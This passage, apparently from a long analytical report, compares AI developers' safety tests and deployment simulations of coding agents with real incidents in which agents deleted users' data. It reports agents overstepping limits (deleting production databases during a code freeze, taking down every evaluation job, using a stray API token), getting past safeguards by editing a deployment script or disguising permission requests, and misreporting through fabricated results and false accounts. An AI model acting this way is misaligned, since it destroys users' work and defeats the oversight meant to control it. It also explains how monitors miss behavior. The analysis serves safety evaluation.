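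The number of cases is missing here too, which makes the gap hard to interpret. With 100 independent cases per model, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, so a gap this size could easily be chance. With 1,000 cases, the standard error would be about 1.6 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The direction of the gap does agree with OpenAI's separate finding that GPT-5.6 was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended.

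The results for Terra and Luna deserve more attention than the card gives them, because OpenAI did not include either model in its deployment simulation and there is little other evidence of how they treat a user's files. Luna overwrote changes in more than twice as many cases as GPT-5.5, which matters to anyone choosing it because it is the cheapest and fastest of the three.

### Broader tests of agent behavior

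OpenAI also scores whether a model asks for the user's confirmation when operating a computer. Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for confirmation in general. The scores for GPT-5.5 were 1.00, 0.98 and 0.94. The test showed almost no difference between the models. None of the three categories is specifically about deletion, and a model that asks before sending a payment may still run a shell command without asking.

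OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, Sol's successor, in realistic browsing and professional computer environments. It reported that Astra was "significantly less likely" than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorized transactions, data loss, excessive access and bypassed controls. The finding combines these actions, so it doesn't show that data loss fell as much as the rest.

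Tenten, a developer blog, reports that in an internal OpenAI test of safety in computer use, the rate of unintended behavior was 22.0% for Sol and 2.4% for Astra. With Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic check on an agent's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. These numbers are second-hand, and "unintended behavior" could cover much more than destruction. If the numbers are right, adding Auto-review to Sol removed about four-fifths of the behavior, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra. Users who can't change models may therefore get much of the benefit by changing the harness.

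### Anthropic's test on production systems

Anthropic's test concerns production systems, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its descriptions of its overwrite test. The rate fell from 8.2% for Opus 4.6 to 0.8% for Mythos Preview.

The size of the fall is encouraging, but the figures come from an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card. They also can't be used to rank Claude models against OpenAI's. Opus 4.6 failed in 8.2% of Anthropic's cases and Sol in 17% of OpenAI's, but the two tests used different tasks and gave the models different reasons to take the destructive option. A tester can also raise either failure rate by making the safe route harder to find.

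Anthropic also studied Mythos Preview's internal activity during destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of the findings, reports that activity patterns linked to calm emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed", reduced the model's deliberation and increased destructive behavior. Patterns linked to frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. These labels describe what the patterns correlate with and don't show that the model feels anything.

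If less deliberation makes destructive actions more likely, a score may depend on how much reasoning the tester allowed. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it plots performance across levels of reasoning effort, but its table of overwrite scores gives one number per model without stating the level. A user who selects a low setting to save time could get a less careful model than the one OpenAI scored. This is speculative because Anthropic's finding concerns a different company's model, but OpenAI could check by running its existing test at several settings.

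### What the scores leave out

OpenAI's descriptions of its overwrite and reversion tests cover a user's changes and data inside the task environment. They don't mention several other ways an agent can destroy data:

- **Files outside the workspace.** An agent in full-access mode can delete a user's photos or another project, neither of which has anything to do with conflicting edits.
- **Live databases and servers.** The PocketOS agent deleted a storage volume, and Sol deleted virtual machines. A test of whether edits survive in project files would catch neither.
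- **Wrongly resolved paths.** An agent may intend to delete a temporary folder and name the wrong location by mistake, as The Decoder reported of the July deletions.
- **Sub-agents.** An agent can start other agents to handle parts of a job, and one may erase another's work. OpenAI acknowledged the danger from multiple agents in March, but the work its training protected was a simulated user's.

A model could therefore improve on both tests without being less likely to cause the losses that attract public attention. The scores are still useful for what they cover, since quietly losing an afternoon's edits is probably more common than losing a database.

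These scores don't measure how often a model destroys something in ordinary use, though they are easy to misread that way. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, thezvi welcomed GPT-5.3-Codex's rise to 88% but pointed out that 12% remained, "so you can't fully rest easy". The caution is sensible, but the score doesn't mean that the model destroys something in 12% of ordinary sessions, because OpenAI built the test cases to be difficult. OpenAI warns that error rates on its benchmark for disallowed content, which also uses difficult cases, don't represent average use, but it attaches no such warning to the overwrite scores.

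The chance of a loss in an ordinary session has two parts:

$$P(L) = P(C)\,P(L \mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(L \mid \neg C)$$

Here *L* is a loss of data and *C* is a conflict with the user's changes as awkward as those in the test. The overwrite test estimates only *P(L | C)*, which is about 0.17 for Sol and 0.12 for GPT-5.5. If one session in 200 contained such a conflict (an invented figure), conflicts would cause a loss in about one Sol session in 1,200 and one GPT-5.5 session in 1,700. If such conflicts were ten times as common, the losses would be too.

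The second part covers sessions without that kind of conflict, such as those where an agent wipes a home directory while nobody is editing anything. The overwrite test does not measure this part, which may contain the most severe losses even if it is very small.

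## Forecasts from simulated and internal use

A scored test covers only the situations its designers thought to build. A developer can find out how a new coding agent behaves in ordinary work by replaying sessions that its staff ran with an older model, or by giving staff the new model and monitoring what it does. OpenAI and Anthropic do both. The results are closer to a forecast of what users will see than a test score is, but everyone in these sessions works for an AI company.

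### Replaying a session with a new model

In OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, a new model takes over old sessions partway through. This is fairly simple for a chatbot, which only has to write the next reply. A coding agent runs commands, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the very damage OpenAI wants to predict. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI therefore imitated the surroundings:

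1. It took coding sessions that employees had run with GPT-5.5 or with an unfinished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and removed the agent's final turn. A turn is everything the agent does in response to one message from the user, which can include many commands.
2. It had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new final turn from the same starting point.
3. Another model imitated the tools. When the agent issued a command, this simulator supplied a response, with the help of a copy of the codebase from the time of the session, a database of past commands and responses, read-only connections to other services, and the record of what originally happened.
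4. A monitor, also a language model, judged the new turn by the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts). It assigned a category of misbehavior and a severity from 0 to 4.

The main advantage over watching real use is that both models start from identical sessions, so a difference in their grades can't come from employees giving the newer model harder work.

OpenAI defines only the top two severity levels. Level 3 is misaligned behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples are deleting data from cloud storage without asking, disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Level 4 is behavior that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI mentions overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success as typical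 low-severity behavior.

Level 3 is therefore a mixture. A model could delete fewer files and upload more passwords, and its level 3 rate might not change.

The grades also depend on the monitor. In April OpenAI tested the monitor it was then using on 21 real internal transcripts that OpenAI had labeled level 3, running each one ten times. The monitor assigned level 3 or higher in 97.6% of these runs, compared with 69% for 63 borderline transcripts. It was less reliable on unfamiliar behavior. When OpenAI removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, fewer than half of the level 3 cases still received a 3, although 95% received at least a 2. Human reviewers mainly read transcripts graded 3 or 4, so they could easily miss a new kind of damage. They are less likely to miss unauthorized deletion because OpenAI already lists it as an example.

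### How realistic the replays are

OpenAI also checks whether the imitation is convincing. It shows a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol itself, the original ending of a session next to a simulated one and asks which is real. In the July card, the judge picked the simulated ending as the real one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

In one simple model of the 42% result, the judge recognizes the fake with certainty in a share *d* of the pairs and guesses in the rest. It then mistakes the fake for the real one in (1 − *d*)/2 of all pairs, so a rate of 42% implies *d* = 0.16. On this model, about one replay in six is obviously artificial, and the judge can't tell the others from real ones.

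In April the simulated ending won 47.5% of the time. The lower figure in July suggests that the replays became less realistic, but a better judge could also explain the drop, since the April judge was an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI research paper, reports a win rate of 11.6% for a tool simulator without reference material and 49.5% for one with all of it. Part of that material, the record of the original session, lets the simulator reproduce service failures and broken connections. These failures matter for studying overeager agents because they give an agent a reason to look for a workaround. The researchers write that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behavior.

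They also note that the original record becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. An agent that starts deleting things nobody mentioned has probably left the original path, so the record gives the simulator the least information in the sessions that matter most.

### What OpenAI forecast for its coding agents

OpenAI has published four comparisons of this kind, the last two in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model related to Astra, to that card on 22 September.

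| Published | New model | Compared with | Level 3 or higher, new model | Level 3 or higher, old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Higher | Lower |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 54,218 tasks (0.063%) | 73 (0.135%) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 of 50,319 tasks (0.083%) | 66 (0.131%) |

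In July OpenAI plotted the rates and described them in the text only as low. The September figures put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol at about one task in 740. If the rate for OpenAI's employees applied to someone who gave an agent ten tasks every working day, that person would see roughly three level 3 actions a year, and whether that is low depends on what the actions are.

OpenAI used different procedures to get GPT-5.5's 0.01% in April and GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.135% in September, so the two figures don't show that the problem grew thirteenfold. It had changed its severity scale slightly by July, and by September it had raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11. It also drew the sessions from different periods. Only the two models in the same row went through the same procedure.

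Even within a row, the counts are small. OpenAI reports a 53% improvement for Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about 30% to 69%. For GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI reports a 36% reduction, and the interval under the same assumption is about 6% to 57%. Astra is very probably better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this measure, but the evidence that GPT-6 Sol is better is weaker.

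In the April card, OpenAI sorted the flagged sessions into subcategories that combined the user's situation with the agent's harmful action. GPT-5.5 was more likely than its predecessor to ignore limits the user had set on code changes, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. These findings are more useful than the headline level 3 rate because they identify the circumstances in which the harmful actions occurred. A user could respond to the second one by choosing a read-only mode before asking about a codebase. OpenAI presented both findings as ways to understand the difference between the two models and did not offer any such advice.

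Two differences in what the monitor can see complicate the comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate test, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol described planned deletions and reversions in its chain of thought more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI cautioned that this made destructive behavior easier to observe and did not necessarily mean there was more of it. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to include incriminating information. Part of both the rise in July and the fall in September may therefore come from how much each model writes down. This probably matters less for plain deletions, because OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can catch highly destructive actions from the commands alone.

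A model may also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Astra's reasoning showed signs of this recognition in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. That is reassuring, although the exclusion only removes cases in which the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning.

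OpenAI published four examples of Astra's level 3 behavior in the simulation. Astra extracted a service's secret key to read Slack messages, edited a deployment script to get past a safeguard, wrote directly to a database after being denied access through the normal route, and gave a recurring helper far broader permissions than its job required. All four are overeager, and none deletes anything. Astra was also flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, despite the overall fall. The simulation's headline figure does not count destructive actions separately. OpenAI does so in its scored tests of workplace tasks, where the rate fell from 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for Astra without extra instructions.

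### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues checked the method against real use, but only for ChatGPT. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and excluded Codex sessions. For 20 kinds of misbehavior, they compared the rate in the simulation with the rate after release. They measured the error as a ratio:

$$E = \max\left(\frac{\hat r}{r},\; \frac{r}{\hat r}\right)$$

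Here $\hat r$ is the forecast and $r$ the rate that users encountered, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026), reports a median error of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big.

Three forecasts for GPT-5.4 Thinking show the range. The rates are per 100,000 turns.

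| Behavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the large rise in lying about tools almost exactly. It predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this to the user as a search), but the rate tripled. The forecast in the middle row was good, but assuming no change would have been more accurate.

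The previous model's rate is hard to beat as a forecast. Across all 20 behaviors, the simulation was closer for 11, and its average score was no better. It did better for behaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, coming closer for 8 of 11. Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that developers most need to know about large changes. But a developer can't tell before release which behaviors will change that much, and using the previous model's rate means forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly for those behaviors.

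The method is better at predicting direction. For types of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least that factor, the simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of the 13. When the other behaviors are included, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

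Most of these tests were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on 6 March, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April. They had not yet looked at the results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them. However, the forecasts in the final comparison were not finished until after the release.

None of the 20 behaviors involves destroying data. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees and tested mainly whether the replays were realistic. When they replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with the same model, the misbehavior rates roughly matched those in the real sessions. This suggests that the simulated tools don't distort behavior much, but it doesn't show that forecasts for a new model will be right, because GPT-5.4 had produced the original sessions.

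In the July card, OpenAI wrote that when it monitored employees' real use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it saw increases similar in size to those in the simulation. This is the closest thing to a test of a coding forecast, and it is useful evidence that the direction was right, and perhaps the size. However, OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison, and the users were again its own staff. If the same monitor graded both sets of sessions, its mistakes would appear in both.

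OpenAI wrote in its June summary that the method makes predictions "checkable after release". Three weeks later, in the GPT-5.6 card, the company reported that it could not fairly check its ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. It promised to make such checks a priority. The card's section on coding agents does not check the April forecast for GPT-5.5 either. Improving the method was presumably worth losing these checks, but the public record of checked forecasts stops at GPT-5.4 and covers only chat.

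Outsiders can't easily fill the gap with public data. When Williams and colleagues tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, the average error rose from 1.75 to 2.44. They write that researchers would need to test separately whether public data can stand in for coding sessions.

### Replaying the sessions that went wrong

Anthropic's counterpart is an evaluation that starts from known failures and is built from Claude Code transcripts. The Claude Mythos Preview card describes it in a section on "destructive or reckless actions in pursuit of user-assigned goals", a phrase close to a definition of destructive overeagerness.

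*Claude Code*, an unofficial summary, describes how Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on real internal sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files, forcing a change to a Git history or killing jobs without permission. Anthropic cut each session just before the destructive action and had each model continue from there. Another model judged whether the new action was destructive. In sessions that Opus 4.6 had originally run, Opus 4.6 took a destructive action about 40% of the time and Mythos Preview about 15%.

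Anthropic chose these sessions because the agent had done damage, but as the 40% figure shows, the same model usually did something else when it started again from the same point. Chance seems to determine much of what an agent does in these situations, so a user who has given an agent the same kind of task many times without trouble may have been lucky.

Choosing sessions this way also creates a bias. The Opus 4.6 sessions were chosen because Opus 4.6 failed in them, so another model would probably look better there even if it was just as destructive overall. Anthropic therefore also ran the comparison on sessions where Mythos Preview had been destructive. Mythos Preview was still the less destructive of the two, according to the same summary. Selection works against Mythos Preview there, so it can't explain that result.

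Between the same two models, the rate of destructive actions fell about tenfold in the test on production systems, but by a factor of less than three in the replayed sessions from Opus 4.6. Both sets of figures come from unofficial summaries. If they are right, one possible explanation is that a model taking over a session starts from the work already done, including any risky approach the earlier model had chosen. A user who switches to a safer model in the middle of a troubled session may therefore get less protection than one who starts a new session.

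Anthropic's replays and OpenAI's measure different things. OpenAI samples ordinary sessions, so it can estimate how often something goes wrong, but 54,218 tasks produced only 34 serious flags for Astra. Anthropic starts its replays at dangerous moments, so it learns much more about what each model does there but nothing about how often a session reaches one. A model that behaves better in those moments might be no safer if it reaches them twice as often.

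Anthropic reportedly also replays a broader sample. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a page on an unofficial wiki, describes a team running about a dozen quick assessments in a 24-hour period before employees could use the model as an agent. One assessment replayed a week of real coding prompts from staff, with a monitor checking for problems. This is closer to OpenAI's approach, although Anthropic apparently did it to decide whether its own staff could safely use the model.

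In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic also reported that reckless and destructive actions were "substantially reduced" compared with Opus 4.7. This comparison is more useful for deciding whether to upgrade than for deciding whether to leave either model alone with a database.

### Failures in the developers' own work

When a developer's employees use a new model, the tools are real, and the person who gave an instruction can say whether the agent exceeded it. But developers usually report such cases as anecdotes, without saying in how many sessions the agent stayed within its instructions.

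In several of these accounts, someone asked an agent to remove something specific from a system that held other people's or other projects' work, and the agent removed or tried to remove something else. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down others as well. According to the unofficial wiki, the model took down every evaluation job on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful. Other examples are the mistaken job deletion in Anthropic's incident log and GPT-5.6 Sol's removal of the wrong virtual machines.

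That is nearly a situation-level warning. It has a trigger (a request to stop or delete a named item), a target (similar items nearby) and an implied precaution (giving exact identifiers and having the agent list what it will remove before it acts). But neither developer presented the pattern as a tendency of its model. Readers have to piece it together from anecdotes in several documents by two companies, and a few selected anecdotes can't show that such requests are riskier than others.

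Another difficulty is that the early Mythos Preview cases concern versions that Anthropic did not release. Anthropic was explicit about this for the model's attempts to cover up what it had done. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a copy of the card's text on a forum, says that monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts and that Anthropic had seen no clear case in the final version. In one episode, an early version was blocked, tried to get around the block by disguising a request for greater permissions, and was blocked again by auto mode.

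The one-in-a-million figure is a rate of concealment, so it doesn't indicate how often the model deleted files. It does show that monitoring real use can detect behavior that rare. OpenAI's simulations operate at a much smaller scale, and OpenAI says the rarest behavior its ChatGPT experiments can measure occurs about once in 200,000 messages.

### From employees' sessions to users' files

In all three cards, OpenAI cautions that its coding forecasts are a signal about risk inside the company and don't directly measure safety outside it, because internal and external use differ.

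Internal use could overstate or understate the risk to customers. OpenAI suspects that the rise in level 3 behavior with GPT-5.6 Sol came partly from greater persistence at the highest levels of reasoning effort, which its employees use widely. Customers on lower settings might see less of this behavior. But a company's engineers probably keep most of their code on shared servers with backups, while someone working alone may have the only copy on a laptop, so the same deletion could do that person far more harm.

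The simulation can also miss some of the worst losses. The simulator works with a copy of the codebase, so a command that would delete someone's photos would not delete any in the simulation, and the monitor would have to recognize the danger from the command or the reasoning. Because OpenAI replays only the last turn, it misses any trouble a new model would have caused earlier in the session. OpenAI's researchers saw no clear benefit from simulating several turns, but they were working with chat.

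Rare events are even harder to forecast. If an agent wrongly deleted important files in one of every 100,000 tasks (an invented rate), a sample of 54,218 tasks would have about a 42% chance of containing at least one such deletion. The developer would probably see no difference between that agent and one with half the rate.

What the method can reasonably forecast is a change between two models. If a developer knows how often users of the old model lose data, it can scale that rate:

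$$\hat r_{\text{new, outside}} = r_{\text{old, outside}} \times \frac{r_{\text{new, simulated}}}{r_{\text{old, simulated}}}$$

If users of GPT-5.6 Sol lost data in one task out of 50,000 (again an invented figure), Astra's 34 flags, compared with Sol's 73, would imply about one loss in 107,000 tasks. This assumes that customers would see the same relative improvement as employees, and that data loss falls in proportion to other level 3 behaviors. The rise in credential searching shows that individual behaviors don't always follow the total. The formula also requires a starting rate from outside the company, which none of OpenAI's three cards provides.

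The forecast is even less reliable for new products. On 29 September, OpenAI added a section to the Astra card about dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and often hand work to other agents. OpenAI tested dots separately. Past Codex sessions are a poor guide to such a product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

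OpenAI may soon be able to supply the missing rate of unauthorized deletions in customers' sessions. With Astra, it began monitoring those sessions for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools, with a system based on the one it uses internally. If it published the rate, users could see whether the forecast of improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol was correct outside the company.

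## Incidents from July 2025 to spring 2026 and the cards then in force

Tests and simulations cover what a developer can set up or observe among its own staff. Users' reports also cover home computers without backups, live databases and harnesses made by other companies, but they are less complete. Matching an incident with a card requires knowing which model was running, and many early reports leave that out.

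A match's grade depends on which part of a card's warning fits the incident. An incident that fits the behavior the card describes, but not the trigger, target or settings, is only a behavior-level match.

### Replit and Gemini CLI, July 2025

Replit hosts software and provides an agent that builds it for customers. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was using the agent during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. On 18 July 2025 he posted that it had deleted his entire production database. The database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Leo's Lightbulbs' *Oopsie Replit AI deletes massive amounts of code and data*. According to *SaaStr*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes, and it also reportedly fabricated data and test results.

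Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable" in a reply reproduced in SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), Lemkin recovered the data manually, and Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

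The deletion counts as overeager because Lemkin had forbidden changes of any kind. Even if the agent was mistaken about which database it was connected to, changing any database went beyond its instructions.

It is unclear which model Replit's agent was running, so the incident can't be graded against a card. Two months earlier, Anthropic had published one card for both Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its remarks about excess initiative applied mainly to Opus 4. Even if Replit was using one of those two models, the grade would depend on which one.

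The other July case involved Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the command line. A product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* dates the incident to 21 July. Two more entries, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* and a longer account in the AI Incident Database, give the sequence:

1. The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there.
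2. Its command to create the folder failed, but it carried on as though the folder existed.
3. It then moved the files to this nonexistent folder. On Windows, a command like that can simply rename the file to the missing folder's name, so each file replaced the one before it.
4. By the end, the agent had overwritten all but one of the files.

Each of these steps served Gupta's request, and the agent never decided to delete anything. A warning that the model doesn't check whether its commands worked would have covered this error, but a warning about overeagerness would not have. The sandbox didn't protect the files because they were inside it.

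A Mashable article reproduced by CCStartup identifies the underlying model as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence for the loss is Gupta's own report on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The report includes what he presents as the full record of commands. It is unclear whether Google had disclosed a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro by then, so this case can't be scored either.

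Both agents produced dramatic admissions of failure afterwards, and both got important facts wrong. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work. Gemini CLI told Gupta that his files had gone to "an unknown location", when it had apparently overwritten them. These mistakes are a further reason to rely on the agents' commands rather than their explanations. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also cautions against treating such statements as real confessions.

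### Home directories and family photographs

Three users reported that Claude Code deleted most of their personal files in the autumn and winter of 2025. Docker describes all three cases in a blog post promoting its sandbox for coding agents. The company has a commercial reason to make agents without a sandbox look dangerous, but the cases come from the users' public posts.

On 21 October, Mike Wolak reported on GitHub that Claude Code had run `rm -rf` from the top folder of a Linux system running inside Windows. His logs recorded thousands of refused attempts to delete system folders, but the agent had permission to delete Wolak's own files and deleted all of them. He had not turned off the approval prompts. According to Docker, the permission system failed to detect how many files the command would affect before Wolak approved it. Anthropic tagged the report as a bug and a security issue.

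A report of 28 November describes a similar loss with a different cause. Claude Code had created a folder named `~` and later tried to remove it by running `rm -rf ~`, without quotation marks around the `~`. A shell replaces an unquoted `~` with the path of the user's home directory before it runs the command, so the agent deleted the home directory.

The third case is the December deletion that Willison publicized. The user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old repository, and its command to remove three folders ended with a stray `~/`. Docker reports that the losses included the Mac's password store, and that losing it logged Claude Code out. The files could not be recovered because the solid-state drive had already cleared the space they occupied.

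The October and November cases look like plain errors. Docker leaves open whether the December one was, suggesting that the agent may have taken "clean up" to include tidying the home directory, which would make the deletion overeager. The November case suggests a simpler explanation. If the old repository also contained a stray folder named `~`, the December command was an ordinary list of four folders to delete, and the agent's only mistake was to leave out the quotation marks. This is a guess, as there is no evidence that such a folder existed, but it seems much more likely than the agent judging somebody's entire home directory to be clutter.

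Docker does not name the model in any of these cases, and Claude Code can run several, so none can be scored against a particular model's card. The newest model also changed during the series, with Claude Opus 4.5 released on 24 November according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, an unofficial release history. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* was therefore the last card published before the December deletion, and its abstract gives only a general assurance of good behavior.

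Docker also describes a loss involving Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent that Anthropic launched in January 2026. Shortly after the launch, Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked it to organize his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. Cowork deleted a folder holding 15 years of family photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files. It used terminal commands, which bypass the Mac's Trash. Davidov recovered the photographs because Apple's iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

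This case is harder to classify because the agent exceeded an explicit limit, which suggests overeagerness, but it may have taken the folder's contents to be temporary files. The case resembles the internal ones at Anthropic and OpenAI in which an agent deleted something other than what it had been told to delete. Docker doesn't identify the model here either, so the case can't be scored. The latest Anthropic card at the time was still the one for Opus 4.5.

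### The Codex app for Windows, March 2026

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, dated 5 March 2026, has a section on accidental destruction of data. A thread on OpenAI's forum, titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, contains reports of mass deletions by the app. One participant dates the first two reports to 6 March and his own loss to 7 March.

The first user was running GPT-5.4 in full-access mode. He had added a project folder and expected the agent to stay inside it, but it deleted more than 370 GB, including installed programs, games and most of his personal files. The second asked GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files in his project folder and lost about 700 GB from his main drive. The third, in Australia, lost months of work, and Windows barely worked on his computer afterwards.

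Fourteen of the accounts in the thread can be sorted by model and by what the user had asked for:

| Model | Delete or tidy something | Another task | Task unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not named | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Six of the nine users who described a task had asked the agent to delete or tidy something, and the other three had asked it to rename or move something. The sample is small and people who post in such a thread are not representative, but the pattern fits OpenAI's warning in the March card that cleanup tasks are risky.

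The rest of that warning matches the fourteen accounts less well. OpenAI said the risk arises in complex workspaces that users or other agents are changing at the same time, but none of the accounts mentions such changes. OpenAI had trained and tested the model to protect a user's work within a shared workspace, but most of these users lost files unrelated to the project. The section also did not mention full-access mode, which most of the users who described their settings had turned on.

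The GPT-5.4 card is a behavior-level match because the reversion scores beside the warning showed that the model itself often lost user work. The cleanup trigger fits only two of the six accounts that name the model, and the target and settings fit none. A user who had read the card on 5 March might have been more careful about asking for a cleanup, but would probably have watched the wrong files.

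Most of these losses look like plain errors. One user asked GPT-5.4 to move downloaded source code from one drive to another. Partway through, the agent reported that Git was no longer available and started searching for it. The user later concluded that the agent had already deleted Git along with about 240 GB of other data. An agent that had cleared the drive deliberately would have had little reason to search for Git. A user of the command-line version reports in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that an agent working in a folder called `00_DRAFTS` moved up one level and deleted every folder whose name began with 0. The deletion pattern seems to have matched far more than the agent intended.

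The card covers plain errors, since the section heading refers to accidental actions. OpenAI's wording therefore covers more of these cases than a warning about overeagerness would have.

The model may not have been the main cause. The first user blamed the Windows app, because he had sometimes enabled full access when using Codex in other editors without losing anything. However, three of the fourteen accounts involve Codex in other programming tools, which weakens this explanation. In one of them, from *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, the user had asked Codex to clean up generated files and lost one small folder outside the project.

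Another user reported losing files under the default permissions, after an error message about the sandbox. OpenAI's documentation from that month says that by default Codex asks for approval before editing files outside the working directory. If the user's account is right, either the sandbox failed or he approved a command without realizing what it would affect. OpenAI's support staff wrote that the team was working to improve Codex for Windows and advised caution with full access, but did not confirm a cause. Many of the command logs that could have shown the cause were probably among the deleted files.

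The user of GPT-5.3-Codex had asked it to delete temporary folders and unneeded output, and it wiped his main drive. In the model's February card, OpenAI had warned that simple cleanup requests can mask dangerous commands, but the trigger it gave for its own models' behavior was a user's conflicting edits. The card again matches the incident in behavior, but not in trigger or target.

The participant from Australia also listed earlier incidents. According to his summary, GPT-5-Codex tried to run `sudo rm -rf /` in September 2025 without being told to. The command uses administrator rights to try to delete everything on a computer. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI's addendum for that model, published the same month, clearly failed to anticipate the incident, since it mentioned mass deletion only as something an attacker might cause. The evidence is weak because it is one user's brief description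 of another discussion, and he doesn't mention any resulting loss.

### PocketOS and the Opus 4.6 card

The PocketOS deletion allows the closest comparison between a card and an incident, because two of the companies involved published their own accounts. The founder of PocketOS, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the agent's actions and the effect on his customers. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the side of Railway, the company that hosted the database. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The two accounts agree on most of what happened:

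1. An agent in Cursor was doing a routine task in the staging (test) system when it ran into mismatched credentials.
2. It found an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, in a file unrelated to the task. The token's purpose was to add and remove web domains.
3. It used the token to send Railway a command to delete a storage volume.
4. The token gave access to everything in the account, and at the time Railway's API carried out such deletions immediately. The volume held the production database.

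Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses, mostly car rental firms. The next morning, some of these businesses had customers arrive whose bookings no longer existed. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the businesses reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the database, and Financial Express's *'AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing'* adds that Crane later confirmed this. Earlier coverage, such as HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, which put the loss at three months of data, is therefore out of date. Crane had believed the recent backups were gone because they were stored on the deleted volume. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate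 offsite copies for disasters.

Railway's account confirms the token, the command and the deletion, but not the model. The claim that the agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 rests on Crane. He emphasized that he had deliberately chosen Anthropic's flagship, and as the customer who configured the agent, he was in a good position to know.

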